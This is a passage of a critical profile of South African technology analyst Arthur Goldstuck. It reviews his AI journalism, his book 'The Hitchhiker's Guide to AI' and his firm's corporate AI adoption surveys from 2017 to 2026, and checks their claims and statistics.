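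Six weeks later he was much more excited. In *Glimpse of the future has audience gasping*, Goldstuck (2017) reported from re:Invent, the yearly conference of Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS chief executive Andy Jassy presented 22 new products and services in two and a half hours, many of them tools to let ordinary businesses use machine learning. Goldstuck thought the speech "may well mark a milestone in the history of artificial intelligence". He also wrote that AWS was on track to increase its revenue by 50% that year, to $18 billion. Amazon later reported $17.5 billion, a rise of 43%.

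The word "milestone" was an overstatement. Some of the tools lasted, and they made machine learning easier for companies to adopt. But the most important AI event of 2017 had already happened in June, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT and its rivals depend on. It appeared in a technical paper, which a columnist who found his stories at company events was unlikely to come across.

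In *IBM aims AI at Africa* (2018), which ran first in Gadget and then in the Mail & Guardian, Goldstuck reports on AI research in South Africa. He opens with complaints that AI had helped spread fake news on social media and brought bias into home loan approvals, and that facial recognition worked better on white faces. He then visits IBM's research laboratory in Braamfontein, Johannesburg, where the scientist Tapiwa Chiwewe tells him that the team is working on "beneficial AI". Its projects include work on air quality, city traffic and the risk of wildfires around Cape Town.

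Most of the article is about EmpowerSolar, a web application for designing solar power systems. Its developer, Ashley Gritzman, had installed such systems before he joined IBM, and knew that many homeowners never asked for a quote because they assumed the price would be far too high. Users enter their location, the direction and angle of the roof, and the appliances they want to run. The application then works out a suitable system and estimates its price, including panels, batteries and installation. Goldstuck clearly explains the application and the real problem it was meant to address.

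As a story about AI, the article is weaker. An algorithm calculates the design, but nothing in the description suggests that the software learns from data, which usually distinguishes AI of this kind from an ordinary calculator. The article relies on Gritzman's doctorate in machine learning for its link to AI. Everyone Goldstuck quotes works for IBM. He also credits Watson, IBM's AI system, with "numerous medical breakthroughs" in fields like cancer research, but describes none. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. Goldstuck doesn't answer the complaints about bias that open the article, because a tool for sizing solar panels has little to do with them.

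Goldstuck (2019) returned to that problem the next January in *AI is all the rage*, where he wrote that the biggest challenge for AI was the ethics of letting software make decisions that affect people.

His firm's surveys were a useful check on the enthusiasm at the conferences. World Wide Worx ran them with Syspro, a business software company. For the 2018 study, the researchers telephoned IT decision-makers at 400 large South African companies. Pazvakavambwa (2018) reported in *SA corporates poised to embrace emerging technologies* that Goldstuck had concluded these companies were ready to adopt the new tools. In Business Day's *South African firms behind the curve in adopting emerging technologies* (2018), he said that few were using them yet but there was "a very high intent" to do so. He put the country two or three years behind developed markets.

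A year later, only 13% of large companies were using AI, according to World Wide Worx's *Corporate SA not in love with 4IR*. "4IR" stands for "fourth industrial revolution", a common label in South Africa for AI, robotics and related technologies. Malinga (2019) reported in *SA falls behind global counterparts in blockchain, AI* that 9% used blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin. Goldstuck called the lack of enthusiasm for AI the most surprising finding, given "the marketing hype that suggests every large business is embracing it".

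Of the companies without AI, 21% planned to adopt it within one to two years. Even if all of them had, fewer than a third of large companies would have been using it by mid-2021. The 2018 talk of companies on the verge of change therefore looks premature, and it illustrates how poorly stated intentions predict adoption in a survey of this kind. Syspro sells software, so it could benefit from telling customers either that they are eager or that they are behind. Still, Goldstuck published a finding that contradicted the industry's marketing and his own expectations.

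Goldstuck told the SA Jewish Report that he began giving a regular talk called "AI for All" in 2020. He said he had been writing and speaking intensively about AI since about 2018, though the columns from Las Vegas and on Dr Goodnight show that he started a little earlier.

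## Generative AI in his books, columns and surveys, 2022 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists were soon asking Goldstuck almost every day to explain it on radio, on television or in print. He told the SA Jewish Report that his daughter heard one of these interviews and asked why he didn't write a book, and that he e-mailed the idea to Pan Macmillan three minutes later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to AI: A Handbook for All*, whose title recalls his 1995 internet handbook, came out at the end of 2023.

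### The Hitchhiker's Guide to AI

Goldstuck wanted one book to serve both complete beginners and people who already worked with AI. He marked the material with five icons for technical difficulty and subject interest, up from the three he had known at PC Review. In her TechCentral review that December, Sandra Laurence writes that he starts by reminding readers how much AI they already use, for example when they follow Google Maps or accept a suggested word in WhatsApp.

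He then explains large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Developers train a model on a huge body of text by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. He notes that "large" refers to the number of parameters, not the amount of text. The trained model produces sentences by predicting what should come next. Goldstuck calls the systems "language models", not "fact models", because nothing in the process tests whether a sentence is true. He advises readers to "always double-check any fact generated by a bot".

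The contrast is slightly oversimplified. A model that has learnt to predict text about South Africa has also learnt many facts about the country, and it will answer most simple questions correctly. Checking is necessary because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Still, the advice was good for a newcomer in 2023.

Laurence says the book's central theme is the contrast between Silicon Valley, where opportunity drives innovation, and Africa, where need does. Some of the supporting material is less convincing. In a chapter on banking, Goldstuck puts South African banks far ahead of American ones and cites the Reserve Bank's 2023 rapid payments programme, which let customers of different banks pay each other instantly. Instant payments don't require AI, so the programme is more evidence of modern banking than of AI, much like the solar calculator in his IBM article.

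### Amazon's recruitment tool

The book also covers bias. At the launch in Sandton on 7 December, Goldstuck called himself "obviously a fan of these companies" but said he was not blind to their mistakes, and gave Amazon as an example. By his account, reported by Mzekandaba (2023) in *Tech expert Arthur Goldstuck’s new book deep-dives into AI*, Amazon used AI to sort job applicants' CVs until someone noticed that it was choosing mostly men. The company had fed it the CVs of people hired in roughly its first ten years, who were mainly male, and it marked down anyone it identified as a woman. Amazon scrapped the software and eventually closed the division that had made it.

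Jeffrey Dastin broke this story for Reuters in October 2018, and his report differs in several details. Amazon's engineers had trained the software on CVs submitted over a ten-year period, so the data came from all applicants, not just those who were hired. The software marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and those of graduates from two women's colleges, so it didn't need to work out who was a woman. Amazon corrected for these terms but couldn't rule out other forms of discrimination, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

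Goldstuck's main point, that the bias came from the data, is correct. But his account leaves out the most useful part of the lesson, which is that deleting applicants' sex from the records would not have solved the problem, because other words on their CVs revealed their sex. He also implies that the tool decided who went forward, which Amazon denied.

He also said AI systems at American banks had been severely biased against people of colour. The banks scored applicants against past successful mortgage holders, who tended to be affluent and white. Mzekandaba's report of the launch names no bank or study for this claim.

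### The African Edge

Pan Macmillan later published a revised edition with the subtitle *The African Edge*. The first edition had chapters on fields such as health, travel and education, while the new one looks at AI through the people who use it, in four sections on creators, builders, the system and the future. Examples in Pan Macmillan's synopsis, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to AI*, include farmers who track bees' movements, pupils with tutors on WhatsApp and musicians who experiment with machine-made beats. Neither the synopsis nor the newspaper review gives a publication date.

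According to the synopsis, AI helped South Africa win the 2023 Rugby World Cup, and Africa "led the way in small language models". The second claim is hard to accept as stated, because Microsoft published the first of its small Phi models in June 2023, more than a year before the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, a small model for African languages.

The new edition has received little real criticism. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of the Witwatersrand, calls the book "informative and accessible" in a comment on the publisher's page. The page also quotes praise from Laurence's review of the first edition. Nova News' *Book review* describes the book as a collection of examples of how AI has helped and hindered various industries, with some practical hints. The reviewer notes that Goldstuck doesn't try to settle whether AI destroys jobs or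 makes people lazy, then asks a chatbot those questions and fills most of the review with its answer.

### Risk and regulation

When the SA Jewish Report asked whether AI would be humanity's downfall or its saviour, Goldstuck compared it to a highway. If people plan, build and maintain it well, it gets them where they are going faster and more cheaply. Some will ignore the safety rules or fall victim to an accident or a crime, but nobody would close every highway because of that. He thought AI would neither save nor doom us, but would only make both outcomes easier to reach. He listed impersonation, cybersecurity, plagiarism and the reinforcement of institutional bias among the dangers. As for the benefits, he expected everyone to eventually have a personal expert for almost any purpose, from tutoring to dating.

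The highway comparison works well for fraud and plagiarism, where a person misuses a tool. It works less well for the Amazon case, where no user misused the system and the fault lay in how the engineers had built it. Goldstuck partly allows for this by asking for good planning and construction, but he also says that the highway does not cause the accident, although a badly designed junction can cause one. The comparison also leaves out many AI researchers' worry that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended.

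At the launch he predicted that governments would start to insist on transparency about language models, including how companies trained them and on what data. Google had announced its Gemini model that week, and Goldstuck took its promises of openness as a sign that the company knew regulation was coming. He did not expect "too much objection from the AI industry", because companies had to earn the trust of consumers and governments.

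He was right that the rules would come. European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act within two days of the launch. Since August 2025, the act has required companies releasing new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data. California passed its own disclosure law in 2024.

He was too hopeful about the companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on complying with the Act in 2025, but Meta refused. It objected to the code as a whole, which also covers copyright and safety, arguing that it went further than the law. Elon Musk's company xAI objected to disclosure itself, and at the end of 2025 it sued to block the Californian law, which it said would force it to give up trade secrets. Even Google's technical report on Gemini described the training data only in broad terms, such as web documents, books and code.

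The South African government published a draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later, the news site News24 found that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he says the failure "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the document. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that he made the withdrawal formal in June, and attributes the fake references to AI hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. If so, someone had skipped the check that Goldstuck recommends in his book. Van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026) reports that a new draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that.

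Limited searches found no column by Goldstuck on the withdrawn policy or on severe risks from advanced AI. His 2025 warnings about governance mainly concerned companies, and he based them on his firm's surveys.

### The GenAI Roadmaps

World Wide Worx worked with the computer maker Dell Technologies and the chipmaker Intel to publish two survey reports on generative AI in South African companies. For the first, in 2024, researchers interviewed 100 decision-makers at large enterprises, according to Bizcommunity. For the second, they surveyed more than 100 mid-sized and large enterprises, according to The Media Online's *What the SA Generative AI Roadmap report reveals* (2025). The share of surveyed companies using generative AI rose from 45% in the first survey to 67% in the second.

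Respondents also said whether their companies had approved the tools. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI at work without their employer's formal approval. World Wide Worx's *The South African Generative AI Roadmap 2025* (2025) gives these figures for the two years:

| Use of generative AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools only | 11% | 15% |
| Both approved and unapproved tools | 10% | 20% |
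| Unapproved tools only (shadow AI) | 24% | 32% |
| None | 55% | 33% |

Approved use therefore rose from 21% to 35% of companies, matching the 35% that said in 2025 that they had implemented generative AI or were doing so. Another 51% had no current plans to implement it formally. In nearly half of the companies in the 67%, all staff use of AI tools was unapproved.

The reports' usual figure for shadow AI, which rose from 24% to 32%, leaves out companies that also had approved tools. With those included, the share rose from 34% to 52%. Even this may be too low, because 72% of respondents to the 2025 survey were IT decision-makers, and employees have good reason not to tell the IT department about tools it hasn't approved.

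Companies' planning lagged well behind their use of generative AI. In 2025 only 14% had a company-wide strategy for it, and a further 22% had one in some divisions. While 37% had no measures for responsible use, 13% had comprehensive safeguards covering safety, privacy and bias. Only 7% monitored for hallucinations, and 6% had controls to prevent data leaks. Goldstuck told The Media Online that companies were using the technology in "a regulatory and ethical vacuum", and that the longer this lasted, the more harm it could do to businesses and individuals.

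The survey recorded very little such harm. One per cent of respondents, or about one company, reported security breaches, privacy breaches or reputational damage, all from shadow AI. Goldstuck could still be right, because a firm that doesn't monitor its AI may not notice when something goes wrong, but his evidence was mainly the absence of safeguards.

The small samples also make the trends uncertain. If both were simple random samples of 100, the 22-point rise in use has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the real increase could be from 9 to 35 points. The margin on the eight-point rise in companies with only shadow AI is about 12 points, so that rise could be due to chance.

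The two samples may also have differed. Bizcommunity called the 2024 companies large enterprises, while 38% of those in 2025 had only 201 to 500 employees. Bigger companies tend to be further ahead with AI, so if the 2024 sample left out the smaller ones, the true rise was probably steeper than reported. But the firm may have used the same cut-off in both years and described it loosely.

Goldstuck sometimes read too much into small changes. Gibson (2025) reported from Goldstuck's presentation of the 2025 results that competitiveness, at 86%, had overtaken productivity, at 83%, as the most common benefit. Goldstuck concluded that companies had "taken their eye off the productivity ball" and were putting the customer first. The gap is about three respondents. The figure for improved customer service, which had more than doubled to 66%, was better evidence for his conclusion. He also said the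 drop from 96% to 90% in the share who considered strategy important to success "tells a story", but random samples of this size could easily differ by that much.

Gibson names Dell as the study's sponsor, and both partners sell hardware for AI. The 2025 report opens with a foreword by Tony Bartlett, who runs Dell's specialist data-centre sales in South Africa. He recommends working with "a trusted partner" and looks forward to what the new AI PCs will do. The report's respondents also identify the main suppliers of hardware for generative AI. Nvidia comes first with 99%, followed by Intel with 93% and Dell with 92%.

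Intel's result is surprising because it had a very small share of the market for specialised AI chips, though its ordinary processors were in many of the computers these companies owned. In a sponsored survey, questions about the sponsors' own products most need an independent check. The findings on missing strategies and safeguards are less flattering to the industry, but they also suit a company that sells AI consulting.

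### The SA AI Index 2026

World Wide Worx published its third annual survey in November 2026 under a new name, the SA AI Index. *SA firms are all-in on AI, but most can't prove it pays* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that 93% of large organisations were using generative AI by then, but only 27% could measure its value. The rise from 45% two years earlier is much too large to be due to chance, even with samples of about 100.

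The firm ran the survey "in partnership with" Altron Digital Business, a South African technology services company, and conducted telephone interviews with 100 decision-makers at organisations with more than 200 employees. *AI adoption surges, but returns remain elusive* (Malinga, 2026) gives these details but doesn't say who paid for the survey. Whoever paid, Altron had a commercial interest in the subject. Its managing director, Craig Stewart, responded to the results by urging companies to build AI into their core operations.

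The index scores each organisation out of 100 on deployment, adoption, workforce, governance and value. The overall average was 34.3, the mean of the five category scores. Deployment scored highest at 43.8 and value lowest at 16.6. Malinga takes the low value score as a sign that the country is struggling to turn its investment in AI into results, but the published answers show only that most organisations had no way to measure the results. Of those surveyed, 73% had no tools to assess whether AI was delivering value and 71% couldn't put a figure on cost savings.

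Among the 30% of organisations with AI in a live business process, 80% reported a positive effect on productivity. The share was 44% among the 52% that were still experimenting and 6% among those with only ad hoc use. Across the three groups, the total comes to just under half, compared with 83% of users in the 2025 survey. The Media Online's *More AI, less belief* (2026) also reported falling confidence in AI's effect on productivity.

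Goldstuck attributed the drop to a change in who was using AI. He said the early adopters were enthusiasts who went looking for gains, whereas now almost everyone uses AI, "often in a shallow way". This is plausible, but newcomers can't account for the whole drop. In 2025, 67% of companies used AI and 83% of those reported gains, which is about 56 in every 100 companies. If all of those had stayed satisfied, at least 56 in every 100 should have reported gains in 2026, however unimpressed the newcomers were, but at most 48 did. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the wording of the questions may have changed, but some early users may also have become less enthusiastic.

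The study recommended moving beyond experiments and embedding AI in daily operations, where "the real productivity gains" emerge. But companies are more likely to put AI into live use when their trials have gone well, so the 80% figure doesn't show that others would do as well if they took this advice. The firm's 2012 finding that small businesses with websites were more often profitable has the same weakness. The reported gains are also mostly respondents' impressions, because few organisations had any means of measuring them.

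A second score, the SA AI Frontier Index, measures the use of AI to develop new capabilities rather than to speed up existing work, and averaged 20.3. 17% of organisations had AI in functions such as product development, quality control or supply chain management, 14% had configured or fine-tuned a model for their own needs, and 7% had developed their own models. On the main index, organisations with more than 1,000 employees averaged 42.6 and those with 201 to 500 averaged 28.

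Goldstuck presented the results mainly as a baseline. "A score by itself means little," he told Malinga, but the firm could now measure changes from 2026. Since 13% of organisations scored 60 or more against an average of 34.3, individual scores probably vary by about 20 points around the average. With another sample of 100, a change of less than about six points in the average could be due to chance.
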